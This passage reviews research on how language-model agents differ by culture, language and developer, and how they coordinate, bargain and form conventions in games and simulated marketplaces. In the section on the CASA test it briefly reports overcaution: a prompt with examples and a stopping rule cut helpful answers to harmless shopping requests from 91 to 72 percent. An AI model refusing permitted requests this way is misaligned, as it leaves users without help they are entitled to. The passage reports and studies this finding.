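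Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive social values, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to those who stood for national sovereignty. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was comparatively favourable to advocates of sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to advocates of central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba also has an international audience in mind, which would make the difference between their models commercial.

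Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes, because most of the companies disclose too little about how they built their models. The models they tested also date from 2024. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) has since extended this kind of work to whether models lean towards democracy or authoritarianism. But how favourably a model describes a politician is weak evidence of whether an agent will invent a rival quote for pump housings.

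### When the order of the options changes the answer

If the question about work is asked again with the numbers reversed, so that 1 means "not at all important" and 4 means "very important", a person with a settled view would switch from 2 to 3. If the model answers 2 again, it has moved from "rather important" to "not very important", a change of 0.33 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Khan and colleagues made this change across 180 questions and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate test, they varied whether the model answered with a number or with words. For comparison, they used the standard deviation between 15 countries on the same questions, which was 0.114. The change in format often moved a model's average answer by more than that. A shift of one option in the same direction on about a third of the questions is enough to do this. A model could therefore look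 closer to Germany with one layout and closer to Nigeria with the other.

This is the main objection to survey-style measurement, and it applies beyond surveys. Khan and colleagues also had models choose between job-application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Asking the models for an explanation before they gave a rating shifted their average preference between long-term and short-term attitudes by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shifted the average for attitudes to hierarchy by only 0.015. Some measurements are evidently much less stable than others, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones.

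Leaving out a neutral option from a question can create a preference in a model's answers. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. It ranked them when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time that option was available.

Researchers also tried to steer models towards the views of particular countries. Even with prompts optimised by software, the models' answers differed from people's answers by almost twice as much, on average, as people's answers differed between countries. For example, French people's answers would be a better guide to German opinion than those of a model told to answer as a German.

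One of their criticisms is that a country's position on a few cultural dimensions is a poor guide to its position on the others, though they found this as true of human survey data as of models. This is a good reason to distrust short questionnaires, but it doesn't show that models differ from people in this respect.

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal, though Khan and colleagues stop short of calling such evaluations "fundamentally invalid". Buyl and colleagues knew of earlier evidence of this instability, and their approach partly addresses it. Their first prompt has no options to reorder, but their second has five, and the same model does the rating, so format may still have some effect. However, format could produce the regional pattern only if it affected Chinese and American models differently and in a politically consistent way, which seems unlikely. The regional differences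 are therefore more believable than any single model's place on a values scale.

### Repeated games in several languages

Games are closer to what agents do on a marketplace, because each agent has to choose an action and then deal with the response. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 penalty points, and if both defect, each gets 6. If only one defects, it gets none and the other gets 10. Whatever the other agent does, defecting is cheaper in a single round, although both would do better by cooperating. (The paper at one point ranks these numbers as if they were rewards, but only penalties fit its description of the options.)

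The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. They saw all previous moves but could not send each other messages. The prompts called the two choices "Option A" and "Option B" to keep moral language out of the game. The researchers ran the game in English and Vietnamese, with penalties at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size.

To identify the strategies behind the moves, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts sequences into categories, on artificial games. It covered four strategies:

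- Always cooperate.
- Always defect, whatever the other player does.
- Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.
- Win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and otherwise switches.

They then applied the classifier to games in Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Vietnamese, played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o. They kept only the games the classifier labelled with more than 90 percent confidence.

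The mix of strategies varied with the language, even though the rules and payoffs stayed the same. It is unclear which language produced the most unconditional defection, because the paper's results are inconsistent. Arabic ranks first and Vietnamese second in the main text, but the appendix ranks English first and lists Vietnamese as having the most unconditional cooperation. The discussion section also describes the study as limited to English and Vietnamese. The study is reasonable evidence that language can affect strategy, but its ranking of languages is too inconsistent to cite.

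Language also affected agents' behaviour in a second game. Three agents each decide whether to put 10 points into a pool, which the game multiplies and then divides equally. If the game doubles the pool, a lone contributor loses 3.33 points, but each agent gains 10 if all three contribute. Among agents instructed to cooperate, the contribution rate was up to 29 percentage points higher in English than in Vietnamese. Mistral Large, however, contributed at almost the same rate in both languages. The effect of language therefore depends on the model, and an operator can't assume that its own agent is or isn't affected.

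Huynh and colleagues suggest that each language calls up cultural norms from the training data, but their results could also reflect confusion about the rules. With Vietnamese prompts and the smallest penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently misread the task and tried to maximise its penalties. An agent that makes this kind of mistake can look selfish or generous for reasons unrelated to Vietnamese culture. The agent named first in the prompt also defected more often. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether Vietnamese speakers would play the same way.

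### Agents that shop for a gift

*Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) introduced CASA, a test that covers online shopping and discussion forums in 17 countries. In one request, a user asks a shopping agent for a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. A clock is a terrible present there because giving one brings to mind a Chinese phrase about sending someone off at the end of life. CASA has 1,225 requests, about half of which break a local norm, and 622 misleading web pages, such as a shop that sells only loud clocks.

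The table gives the share of norm-breaking requests for which GPT-4o's answer recognised the problem.

| Set-up | Shopping | Forums |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 18% | 57% |
| Web agent | 8% | 8% |
| Web agent described as having "cultural and social awareness" | 9% | 16% |
| Web agent with two relevant examples and a rule on when to stop | 26% | 51% |

The model clearly had information that it did not use when acting as an agent. Qiu and colleagues suspect that agents pick out the keywords they need for the task and lose the rest of the information. On the misleading shopping pages, GPT-4o chose an unsuitable product 46 percent of the time.

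The last two rows are the most useful for an operator. In the shop, concrete examples and a clear rule achieved much more than a flattering job description, which had little effect. But the prompt with examples and a rule could also make an agent overcautious. It reduced GPT-4's rate of helpful answers to harmless shopping requests from 91 to 72 percent.

CASA is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o completed fewer than 10 percent of general web tasks in a similar environment, so some of its cultural failures on CASA were probably failures to operate a website. CASA's requests were all in English, and GPT-4o also served as the judge.

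Newer tests make the cultural cues harder to spot. In *CCBENCH* (2026), which uses health questions, the user doesn't name a culture, so the model has to infer the user's norms from their earlier behaviour in the conversation. *CultureConverse* (2026), which covers practical tasks in East and Southeast Asia, bans phrases such as "save face" from the simulated user's messages. In some of its scenarios, custom conflicts with the law, for instance over bribery or false documents.

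Researchers are also paying more attention to working conventions. *WorldBench* (2026) uses tasks built separately in seven languages rather than translated from one English set, with dates, currencies and documents that fit the place. An agent that read 05/06 as May 6 instead of 5 June in a German task would presumably make mistakes. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) scores an agent's conduct over a whole conversation against a checklist of local norms. The agent gets 1 for full compliance, 0 if it only leaves something out, and −1 for a single faux pas.

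*CultureForest* (2026) found that even leading models often failed to apply their substantial cultural knowledge. They did much worse when questions were open-ended, and their performance varied widely between regions. Letting them reason for longer helped only a little and sometimes widened the regional differences.

Most of these tests concern how an AI treats a person. *Cultural Compass* (2026) separates norms between people from norms between people and AI, and cites evidence that people expect less reciprocity from an AI than from another human. It is even less clear what one company's agent should expect from another's, for example whether the purchasing agent should return the favour if the sales agent includes free samples.

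### Language, developer's country and governing law

A "Chinese" result could come from the Chinese language, a Chinese developer or Chinese law. In the Shenzhen order, the supplier could easily run its sales agent on a French model, negotiate in English and still be subject to Chinese law. To find out which factor matters, a researcher has to change one and keep the others the same.

| Variable | What to change | What to keep the same |
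|---|---|---|
| Language | The language of the prompts and messages | Model, content of the instructions, governing law |
| Developer's country | The model, using several developers from each country | Language, instructions, governing law |
| Governing law | Only what a company altered in order to comply with a law | Language, developer and everything else about the agent |

Language is the easiest of the three to isolate. Huynh and colleagues isolated it by running the same game with the same model in two languages, although translation can also make the rules clearer or more confusing.

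The effect of the developer's country is harder to isolate because staff, customers, training data and law all vary with it. Averaging over several developers helps a little. One of Gemini and Grok is more favourable to progressives than the other, and US law is unlikely to explain the difference because both developers are American companies.

Governing law is the hardest influence to isolate. Comparing a model before and after a company adapts it to a new law would also capture any other changes the company made in the meantime. Comparing a developer's domestic and foreign services has a similar problem, because the developer may have adapted each to its customers as well as to the law. Usually only the company knows why it made each change. Buyl and colleagues propose that regulators require transparency about design choices that affect a model's ideological stance. If developers also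 had to state which refusals they added to comply with each law, researchers could switch those refusals off in a test copy and see how the model behaved without them.

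## Why willing agents can still fail to cooperate

Two agents can both want a deal, have nothing to gain by cheating, and still fail to make one because they follow different rules. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation fails because each agent gains by cheating. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026), a legal paper on agents that license creative works, draws this distinction by listing miscoordination and conflict as separate ways such a market can fail.

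### When each side prefers a different rule

In a pure coordination game, such as choosing the date format in the Shenzhen order, the players do well if they choose the same option, and they don't care which one it is.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with a bargaining problem. Here too there are several ways to cooperate, and both sides prefer any of them to failure, but each side has a different favourite. Each way of cooperating is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Each is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative makes one side better off without making the other worse off.

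Suppose the marketplace lets the two agents choose how to close an order. A person confirms the order under rule H, and the platform settles it automatically under rule A. The Stuttgart firm prefers H because its managers want to check large purchases, while the Shenzhen supplier prefers A because the deposit arrives at once. The table gives invented payoffs, with the purchasing agent's first.

| | Sales agent follows H | Sales agent follows A |
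|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent follows H | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Purchasing agent follows A | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this game "Battle of the Sexes" or "Bach or Stravinsky." "Both follow H" and "both follow A" are equilibria, but the payoffs don't show which one to expect. If the agents haven't interacted before and must choose at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do.

There is a third equilibrium, in which both agents choose at random. Let q be the probability that the sales agent follows H. The purchasing agent then expects 3q from following H and 2(1 − q) from following A. It is willing to choose at random only if these are equal:

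3q = 2(1 − q), so q = 2/5

The sales agent therefore follows A, its own favourite, with probability 3/5. By the same calculation, the purchasing agent follows H with probability 3/5. They match on H with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25 and on A with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25, so they match 48 percent of the time. Each agent expects

6/25 × 3 + 6/25 × 2 = 1.2

Each agent would get 2 even from the rule it likes less, if both followed it. Instead, more than half of the orders fail, although both firms want every order to succeed.

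The platform can solve this by flipping a fair coin and announcing the result to both agents, who follow H after heads and A after tails. Each agent then expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5. Nobody has to enforce the result, because an agent that ignores it while the other follows it gets 0 instead of at least 2. If the firms trade often, alternating between H and A gives the same average.

### Language models in coordination games

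People who play this game repeatedly often take turns. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 instead kept choosing its own favourite, even with different prompts and payoffs. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end of a series of rounds, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Letting agents talk does not reliably help either. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick's coordination improved modestly over the rounds without messages and declined slightly with them, though the number of runs was small.

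*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from different developers, without giving the models a chance to agree on anything beforehand. In one game, one agent, Alice, sees whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall. She can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that her partner, Bob, can see the animal. They both get 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he is wrong. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

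Using the light would be best if Alice and Bob had agreed what "on" meant. Since they haven't, Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees each of them 5. Most pairs of models did much worse. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but still used "on" for cat. Its partner, GPT-5.2, decided that "on" naturally meant dog.

These agents had identical interests, so different values can't explain the failure. Even copies of the same model had trouble. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of cases, but in only about 5 percent when the prompt said its partner was an identical copy. It apparently assumed, wrongly, that the copy would find the same meaning natural. Hayler and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each paired with itself, on nine such games, and both failed often in seven of them. Translating the cat-and-dog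 game into German also changed some models' choices, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

More capable models did not consistently do better. The small Qwen3-14B played the safe strategy, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2. Giving every agent the same short text of general principles for coordination did help, and the agents then consistently took the safe 5. But competing developers would have to agree on such a text before their agents met.

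### When agents disagree about what is fair

The coin works well in the marketplace game because the two sides' positions mirror each other. Stastny and colleagues study a game without this symmetry. In marketplace terms, suppose following H now gives the purchasing agent 4 and the sales agent 1, while following A gives each 2. The table compares three standards from bargaining theory.

| Standard | Both follow H (4, 1) | Both follow A (2, 2) | Fair coin (3, 1.5 on average) |
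|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: the total | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian: the payoff of whoever gets less | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash: the two payoffs multiplied | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

Each standard leads to a different solution, and none is biased towards either firm, since swapping the firms' names would not change the scores. This is normative disagreement, in which agents all want to cooperate but favour different standards of fair cooperation. Not every selfish demand counts as normative disagreement. If the choice were between (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player might prefer the second outcome, but no impartial standard would support it.

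To see what such disagreement does, Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of simple agents, then split up the pairs and matched agents that had never met. They used four games:

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma.
- The Coin Game, in which two players on a grid get 1 for any coin they pick up but lose 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour.
- A repeated version of the game in the table above.
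- An asymmetric Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players can take a "cooperation" coin only together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can take a "disagreement" coin.

The first two games have one obvious form of cooperation, while the last two have several. In the asymmetric Coin Game, for instance, the players get the highest total by always taking the cooperation coins, but someone who cares about equality would let the less favoured player take some disagreement coins too.

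One of the two training methods, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), gives agents no standard of fairness and has each agent consider how its own changes will affect what the other learns. The other method, a form of tit-for-tat, starts from a chosen standard, which was the total payoff for some agents and the total minus a penalty for inequality for others. Each agent learns one way of playing that maximises its standard and another that punishes the opponent, and it switches to punishment when it detects cheating.

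The experiment scored pairs of agents generously, giving 0 if cooperation failed and 1 if the pair reached the best possible outcome under any of the standards. In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents that had never met usually cooperated. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a standard and much worse if they didn't. Some tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game also mistook disagreement for cheating and punished opponents for taking coins that the opponents' own impartial standard allowed.

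The LOLA results for the asymmetric Coin Game are weaker evidence. Most of those agents learned to play in a roughly egalitarian way, and the researchers labelled the ones slightly closer to the highest total payoff "utilitarian". The two groups differed only slightly, and failure to cooperate increased only slightly when they met.

### Agents that can switch standards

A norm-adaptive policy is a strategy that can cooperate under more than one norm, depending on the counterpart. Stastny and colleagues built one by giving the tit-for-tat agent a set of standards instead of a single one. The agent starts with any standard in the set. If the other agent seems to be following a different standard, the first agent picks again at random from its set. It still punishes cheating, but it checks for a difference in standards first.

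The table gives the scores in the asymmetric Coin Game for agents that had not trained together.

| First agent's standard | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The cooperation score was only 0.12 when the first agent cared only about the total and the second about equality. Making the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first one flexible raised it to 0.91. One flexible agent was therefore enough for most of the improvement. In the simpler repeated game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of standards did not overlap.

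When the players' standards were swapped, the score was 0.92 without any flexibility, probably because the game favours one player. A favoured player that cares only about the total punishes the other for taking extra coins. After the swap, the favoured player would allow the extra coins, but the other never takes them, so there is nothing to punish. A difference in standards may therefore do serious harm only when one side claims more than the other will grant.

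These agents, none of which was a language model, had advantages that a purchasing agent wouldn't have. They knew each other's payoffs exactly, whereas the Shenzhen supplier has good reason to exaggerate how much it needs a quick deposit. The researchers had also written a short list of standards for them to choose from and fixed the switching procedure in advance.

### Flexible agents and stubborn ones

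If a flexible agent meets one that accepts only its own favourite rule, they will end up using the stubborn agent's rule. In the first marketplace game, with payoffs of 3 and 2, the flexible agent then gets 2 and the stubborn one gets 3. Two flexible agents settle on H or A equally often, so each averages 2.5. Two stubborn agents with different favourites get 0. (This ignores the first few rounds, when a flexible agent is still searching.)

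An operator that expects flexible counterparts therefore does better with a stubborn agent, and one that expects stubborn counterparts does better with a flexible agent. If p is the share of stubborn agents on the marketplace, the two designs do equally well when

3(1 − p) = 2p + 2.5(1 − p), so p = 1/5

At that point, two stubborn agents meet in only 4 percent of pairings, and every agent averages 2.4, twice what agents get by guessing. With these invented numbers, flexibility is worth some exploitation, though operators that can advertise their stubbornness before a deal might upset the balance.

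Better engineering can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose a purchasing agent whose strategy is built around H meets a sales agent whose strategy is built around A. If the purchasing agent could get more than 2 this way, following A would not be an equilibrium, because the purchasing agent would gain by abandoning it. The same reasoning applies to the sales agent and H. So each gets at most 2, even though the coin would have given them 2.5. Stastny and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. An agent designed to exceed the limit against counterparts with many different standards is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so a counterpart can exploit it.

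They also prove that agents can do far worse than the limit. If each treats the other's standard as cheating and punishes it indefinitely, both can end up with no more than they would get against an opponent trying to hurt them.

Language models may be easy to exploit even if no one planned it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that calculate their moves from probabilities). The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and often rejected offers, while the language models accepted most of them. The overall gains from trade could still look similar, so an operator that checks only how many deals close might not notice that its agent concedes too much.

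Telling an agent to be fair doesn't necessarily make it flexible. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), two language-model agents bargained over road space, one representing automated vehicles and the other human-driven ones. When only one agent had a fairness goal, the rate of agreement differed by 29 percentage points depending on which agent it was. The gap was 16 points when the agents lacked specialist knowledge of traffic. One suggested reason is that an agent that knows about traffic can interpret fairness as allowing for vehicles' different safety needs rather than as making concessions.

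### Is the failure structural?

Besides conflicts between laws, Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a conflict between agents' values. They argue that agents developed under the EU, US and Chinese frameworks learn different ideas of what is acceptable. One agent might insist on asking a human before it proceeds, and another might treat this as an obstruction, though neither is malfunctioning. They call the resulting coordination failures "structural rather than incidental" and say that no individual agent can resolve them by improving its own behaviour. They attribute this to research on multi-agent systems but cite no study.

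The experiments by Stastny and colleagues support part of this claim. Their agents worked as designed, followed impartial standards and still scored 0.12 together. But the claim that no individual agent can resolve such a failure is too strong, because a single flexible agent raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91. The flexible agent may have to accept a worse share of the gains, but the two agents cooperate.

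The link between national frameworks and agents' behaviour is also weaker than the argument needs. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. In coordination games, the models' success rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with no systematic difference between developers. Cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma varied far more, from 1.5 percent to 71.5 percent. But the least cooperative model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, and the most cooperative, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both come from American companies, and OpenAI's models alone ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent. The Stuttgart firm would therefore learn more from knowing which model its supplier uses than from knowing where the model's developer is based.

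Affonso's coordination results are only rough evidence on this point. They include matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by not matching the other. The nine frontier models also played only against fixed programs, so the study doesn't show how they would coordinate with one another.

Observers may also blame values for failures that have other causes. Hayler and colleagues found that agents with identical goals, and even copies of one model, could fail at the cat-and-dog game. If the players had been a German firm's agent and a Chinese firm's agent, an observer could easily have attributed the loss to incompatible value frameworks.

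A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Two agents will keep failing to cooperate if they have no acceptable standard in common and nobody changes what either will accept. Developers could cause this by training agents to insist on a single standard, although an operator could then switch to another model. A law can also cause it, and an operator can't waive a law.

### A legal duty removes options

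We can add to the first marketplace game an invented German law that requires a person to confirm every order above 30,000 euros. A purchasing agent that treated this law as a cost would break it whenever the sales agent insisted on A. If breaking the law brings an expected fine worth 1.5, the purchasing agent's payoff when both follow A falls from 2 to 0.5. That is still more than 0, so "both follow A" remains an equilibrium.

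A duty works differently. It removes A from the purchasing agent's options altogether, which leaves only one row of the table:

| | Sales agent follows H | Sales agent follows A |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent follows H | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

A sales agent that knows about the law will follow H, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0. The duty solves the coordination problem, and the firm it binds gets its preferred rule. But the platform's coin no longer works as designed, because the purchasing agent would have to break the law to follow it when it lands tails.

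The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a negotiator can gain from being visibly unable to concede. A legal duty gives a firm this advantage, so firms have a reason to claim duties they don't have. The sales agent usually can't check such a claim. If it always gives way, anyone can exploit it by inventing a law, but if it never does, it loses orders that the buyer could lawfully place only under H.

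Now suppose that a Chinese law, also invented, requires the supplier to use automatic settlement. The sales agent can then no longer follow H, so the only cell left is a mismatch, where both agents get 0. This is a conflict of duties, as defined earlier. Taking turns or switching standards can't help, because neither agent has a lawful alternative.

The firms could still look for a third rule. For example, a manager in Stuttgart could confirm the order before the agents accept it, and the platform could then settle it automatically. This would satisfy both laws only if the German law allows confirmation in advance and the Chinese law's ban on human checks applies only after acceptance.

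## How conventions form and split in groups of language-model agents

On a real marketplace, the Stuttgart and Shenzhen agents would each meet hundreds of partners, and a habit that works with one may fail with the next. Researchers use the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to pick the same name, to study how a whole group comes to share a habit. All names are worth the same, so the players don't bargain over a favourite as the Stuttgart and Shenzhen agents did over rules H and A.

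### The naming game, step by step

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language models as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent sees ten letters in random order and a record of its last five interactions, with its own choice, its partner's choice and the points.
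3. Both choose a letter at the same time, without exchanging messages.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their memory, and the program draws another pair.

If a share x of an agent's partners use a letter, choosing that letter earns the agent an average of 100x − 50(1 − x) = 150x − 50 points. Guessing among ten equally common letters therefore loses 35 points a turn on average, and the best choice is the most common letter. But the agents can't see how common each letter is. The prompt describes a game with a single partner and doesn't mention a group, and agents get no bonus if the whole group agrees.

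The standard group had 24 agents, all copies of one model, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. With every model, the groups came to use a single letter. This usually took about 15 population rounds, a unit that adjusts the number of interactions for group size. Groups using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of population rounds, and groups could also agree when choosing from all 26 letters.

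The reward for agreeing probably helps agents reach consensus. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents with no incentive to agree settled on the same arbitrary choice only if the group was small enough. The size limit depended on the model.

### A group can have a preference that its members lack

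Groups settled on some of the ten letters far more often than others, although all ten should have been equally likely, and the favourites differed between models. Ordinary bias is part of the reason. When given the full alphabet, agents overwhelmingly started with A, and the groups settled on it.

The cases in which the agents started out neutral are more surprising. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced one of these cases using Llama 3.1, with only two letters to choose from, Q and M. The table shows which letter an agent chose, depending on what it remembered.

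| What the agent remembers | Chooses Q | Chooses M |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| Played Q and met M, then played M and met Q | 45.1% | 54.9% |

The last two rows describe the same experience with the letters swapped. Agents chose M 84.8 percent of the time in the first of these rows, and they would have chosen Q equally often in the second if they had treated the letters alike. They chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Across all the likely memories, 56.3 percent of agents chose M in their third interaction. Other agents then met M more often, had more successes with it and repeated it, until the group settled on M.

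A developer that tests an agent alone would miss this. If date formats worked like letters, a purchasing agent could show no preference between 05/06 and 06/05 in that test and still belong to a group that nearly always settles on writing the month first.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how stable a convention is in groups where every agent remembered only success with one letter. They added committed agents, which always played the other letter. When the share of committed agents was below a threshold, most of the group kept its letter, but above that threshold everyone switched.

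In experiments with people, overturning a convention took a committed minority of about 25 percent of the group. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent for Llama 2. Conventions were harder to overturn when they used the letter the group tended to favour. Llama 3.1 groups that began with the less favoured letter abandoned it even without any committed agents.

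*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found a similar spread with more models. Two models switched conventions when committed agents made up 20 percent of the group, five needed 30 percent or more, and two never switched at any share tested. There is no general figure for the share of agents needed to change a marketplace's conventions, and using the 25 percent figure for humans would be a mistake.

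### Do the agents already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the groups discovered anything. Papers on coordination games are probably in the models' training data, so the agents may be reproducing outcomes described there. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that they should repeat a successful choice. They were worse at predicting that everyone would converge.

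Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code makes agents keep the last name that matched, which by itself makes later matches more likely. They think disguising the game with strange symbols wouldn't help, because a model would still recognise its structure. A convincing test would need a game that is in no model's training data but is still informative about human behaviour.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argue that the rule about matched names is a standard part of the game and can't explain why one name beats another. They asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. An agent that followed the textbook advice for two players would stick to the first name that worked. Different pairs would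 then settle on different names, and the group would never agree. An agent following a memorised script would also keep a settled name even if a few others kept using a different one.

The reply is persuasive about collective bias and committed minorities, since Llama 3.1 would not have learned from a textbook to prefer M to Q. It is less persuasive about agreement itself, because models may have learned from training data both to repeat what works and to adapt when it stops working, which could be enough for a group to converge. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that leakage is a problem for some other games, such as the ultimatum game, where most models' output included statements that they were relying on the published literature.

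An even simpler explanation for some agreement is that the agents are copies with a shared favourite, so they have little to negotiate. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, groups of five models matched in each of their first twenty interactions, although a random match had a one-in-ten chance. When each agent saw the names in its own order, agreement took 75 to 129 interactions, but the groups settled on the same names as before.

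Recent models have also passed a test that leakage would probably have made them fail. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents divided points between their own group and another. Social psychology textbooks report that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 divided the points equally at first. After it saw a scripted history in which its own group favoured the other one, it favoured the other group too, the opposite of the textbook result. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but refused to copy favouritism towards its own. The test covers fairness between groups, not naming, so it addresses only part of the objection.

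### Who meets whom, and what they remember

On a marketplace, agents rarely meet at random. A Stuttgart buyer deals mostly with its usual suppliers, and those suppliers often know one another. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, put 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash into eight fixed networks where every agent had three neighbours. In four networks, short chains of contacts linked everyone. The other four had tighter neighbourhoods, with longer chains connecting one neighbourhood to another. The agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions, and the researchers ran the game 432 times.

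The table shows how many interactions passed before the number of letters in use stopped changing much.

| Network | Memory of 2 | Memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Short chains between agents | 419 | 615 |
| Tight neighbourhoods | 926 | 190 |

When agents had a long memory, the tight neighbourhoods settled fastest, but on different letters. Agents in each neighbourhood kept confirming their shared choice and remembered those confirmations. Agents in these networks still matched in about 89 percent of their final interactions, because most had neighbours who used the same letter. A marketplace operator who tracked only the rate of successful deals could therefore miss that the marketplace had split.

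Most of the failures involved the agents that connected one neighbourhood to another. These agents did worse than their peers in all eight networks, and a longer memory generally widened the gap because it held more contradictory experience. In the Shenzhen order, the carrier's agent would be in this position if German and Chinese firms had different habits.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups, of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The agents chose between two words, such as "he" and "she". Querying a model for every decision would cost too much, so the researchers used tables from earlier work that give the probability of each answer for every possible memory an agent could have. The tables cover four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

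Groups on sparse networks took up to twelve times as long to agree as groups in which anyone could meet anyone. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won whatever the network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run when anyone could meet anyone, but "he" won every run when each agent had only four contacts.

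The structure of the network also changed how easily committed agents could take over. On the most uneven network, where a few agents had many contacts, the median threshold was 3 percent when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16 percent when they were placed at random and 35 percent when they had the fewest. If these results carry over to commerce, a few logistics agents with many contacts could matter more than thousands of small buyers.

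### How matching similar agents creates cliques

A platform can change the network while agents use it, for example by recommending partners. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested what happens when a program pairs agents with similar preferences. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they could read how strongly each agent leaned towards each label.

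Their program paired two agents only if the distance between their preferences was below a limit, for instance 0.25. Suppose that two groups have formed, with centres 0.6 apart, and that every agent is within 0.1 of its own group's centre. Two agents from different groups are then at least

0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4

apart, so the program never pairs them. Each group meets only itself, grows more certain and has even less chance of meeting the other.

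In groups of ten agents from several model families, this rule produced agreement at the end of 21 of 189 runs, but the agreement never lasted through the final 20 rounds. The rule also left some agents without a partner for long periods. With random pairing and the same number of meetings, 78 of 189 runs ended in agreement. When the program gave every agent a partner each round but still chose the most similar ones, none of the 27 runs ever reached agreement. When agents had a memory and the program paired members of different groups, 14 of 18 runs ended in agreement.

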